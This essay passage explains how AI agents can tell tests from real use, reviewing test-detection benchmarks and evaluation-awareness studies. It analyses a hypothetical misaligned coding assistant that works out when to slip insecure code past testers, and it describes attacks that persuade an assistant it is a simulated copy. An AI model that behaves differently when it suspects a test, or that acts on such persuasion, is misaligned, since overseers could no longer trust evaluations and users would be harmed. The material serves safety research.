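As a remedy, Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend "reality feedback", an observation that the adversary can't alter. In the pole task, a program trained to use such an observation resisted the attacks much better, and a true reading of the pole helped more than a true reading of the cart. The warehouse's delivery note gives the clerk the same kind of check. One true observation can expose an illusion that the agent couldn't detect by studying the false ones, provided it carries relevant information.

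### How well language models recognise tests

An illusory attack shows false surroundings to a real program, whereas a copy in an adversary's offline search runs entirely inside a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no sure way to tell whether it is in a simulation, because it perceives the world as a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce exactly.

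The more contact an agent has with the world, the harder it is to simulate convincingly. In one example, Alice and Bob each write a program that reads a list of numbers and returns the amount its owner will donate to charity. A trusted third party can run these programs in nested simulations, and neither program can tell which run is real. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts to send the money, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' websites.

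Language models have so much contact with the world that they can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

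A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The two studies used different records, so the figures don't show how fast the ability has grown. Li and colleagues also found that using one fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by as much as 0.08. Every model they tested for this judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. Models may therefore be responding to writing style in some cases where they seem to recognize a test.

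#### From recognition to behaviour

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider this unprompted. According to figures the paper cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned, without being asked, about being in a test in up to a third of certain runs, and the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These are lower limits, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

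*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six public models could separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 at the best point in each network. The models therefore carry this information, but it may never affect what they do. For this reason, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 public models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions. It found that the internal signals persist when researchers reword the prompts, and that researchers can manipulate the signals directly. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which such manipulation changed how safely a model behaved, so the signals affect behaviour in at least some models.

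Even a model that scores well at detecting tests has little basis for acting on its suspicion if tests are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, roughly what a score of 0.88 allows. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, only about 0.4% of the conversations it flags are tests. A model that behaved differently whenever it suspected a test would do so almost entirely with real users.

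An agent can also recognise a laboratory's tests more easily than an adversary's, because many laboratory tests are short exam-like questions or contrived scenarios. Someone rehearsing an attack on an email agent can fill the fake mailbox with real emails. An adversary that has the model's weights might even use the researchers' methods to suppress the model's internal signal of suspicion.

### How suspicion makes a simulation less informative

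An agent misleads its testers if it behaves differently when it suspects a test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by switching to a cleaner mode when it detected an emissions test. This behaviour doesn't require a plan. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers wanted to stop simulated organisms from multiplying fast. The researchers measured the rate only at certain times, and the organisms evolved to multiply fast at all other times.

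The same paper analyses a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant may be misaligned, which here means that it gains from slipping insecure code into real use. The company catches any insecure code in the tests, and releases the assistant only if it finds none. The outcome depends on what a misaligned assistant can recognise:

| A misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses if it passes |
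|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time, whatever the company does | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't recognise tests, but chooses its rate of misbehaviour | 37% | 10 |
| Sees a sure sign of real use in 1% of uses | 100% | 100 |
| Always knows whether it is in a test | 100% | 10,000 |

The second row comes from choosing the rate p that maximises

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p,

which is the chance of passing times the number of insecure programs afterwards. The best choice is p = 1/1001. The company then has a 63% chance of catching the assistant, and limits the damage if it doesn't.

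The third row shows why occasional recognition is enough to defeat the tests. Let Q be the share of real uses with a sure sign, such as a news event that happened after the company wrote the tests. The assistant can misbehave safely in those and behave well everywhere else. Taking risks in unclear cases as well would change its expected gain to

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000 × (Q + (1 − Q)p).

This is highest at p = 0 whenever Q is at least 1/1001. So if even one real use in 1,000 is recognizable as real, the assistant never risks exposure, and the company learns nothing from its passing the tests about whether it is misaligned. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. The company is better off if some tests are recognizable as tests instead. The assistant then treats unclear cases as probably real and may misbehave in them, so the company can still catch it with a test that looks real.

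These numbers assume an assistant that plans perfectly and cares only about what it does in real use, which no current model is known to do. But they show how much the trust game depended on the assumption that Bobble's AI can't tell a test from real use.

#### Whether suspicion protects the agent

An honest agent could try to mislead an adversary by behaving differently when it suspects a simulation, for example by refusing all payments. The adversary's copy would then seem safer than the real agent is, and searching the copy for weaknesses might find nothing.

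An adversary that runs a copy of the agent can see when the copy refuses, and can keep changing the simulation until the refusals stop. The agent's suspicion is part of its decision rule, so the adversary only has to find an input that exploits the agent without arousing suspicion. Similarly, virus writers try to keep their viruses from running on the decoy machines that antivirus companies set up, and the companies make the decoys more realistic. Suspicion gives lasting protection only if it depends on something the adversary can't reproduce, such as a reply from a device that holds a secret key.

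### How an adversary can exploit suspicion

If an agent acts differently when it thinks it is in a simulation, an adversary can also exploit this by convincing it that a real situation is simulated. A fraudster might tell a clerk that the company is running a security drill and that no money will really move if the clerk approves the payment. This lie wouldn't change the decision of a clerk who treats drills exactly like real payments.

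AI safety researchers have described a stranger version of this for an AI assistant that does whatever it predicts its user would do. To keep the predictions accurate, its designers have the user make the decision in a randomly chosen 1% of cases. In their scenario, the assistant receives a message telling it to run a program. The message says that the program will create N copies of the assistant, each in exactly its present state, and that in those copies a second program will replace the user and always decide to run the first. It adds that someone may already have attacked this computer in the same way.

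The real user would delete the message. But the assistant has to predict the decision of whoever is in the user's place, and in a copy, the attacker's software makes that decision. Let ε be the chance that an attack is already under way, and suppose the assistant considers itself equally likely to be the original or any of the N copies. Then the odds that it is a copy are about εN to 1, even if it would never run the program itself. If ε is one in a million and N is a billion, the odds are 1,000 to 1. The assistant therefore predicts that "the user" will run the program, and runs it. On the real computer, this starts the attack that the message described.

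The attack requires an assistant that takes seriously the possibility that copies of it exist and gives more weight to situations with more copies. The attacker doesn't need to have made any copies beforehand. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should weight situations by its number of copies, and an assistant that doesn't may assign the attack a probability no higher than the original one in a million.

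Designers can reduce the danger without settling that question. They could add a monitor that checks with the user whenever there is at least a one-in-a-million chance that the user would consider an action a disaster. In the example, the assistant is about 0.1% sure that it is real, which is a thousand times the monitor's threshold. An attacker could respond by claiming a much larger N, since a bigger number is just as easy to write, so the monitor must also assign lower probabilities to larger claims. If many assistants share their users' corrections, correcting one assistant's mistake can protect the rest, provided harmful actions are slow enough for the correction to arrive in time.

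Designers could also train the assistant to act as though it is always the real one, even when it knows that copies exist. Messages about simulations then don't affect its behavior, and honest tests show how it will behave in real use. But an adversary's simulations become just as accurate, so the assistant needs protections that still work when the adversary can predict it.
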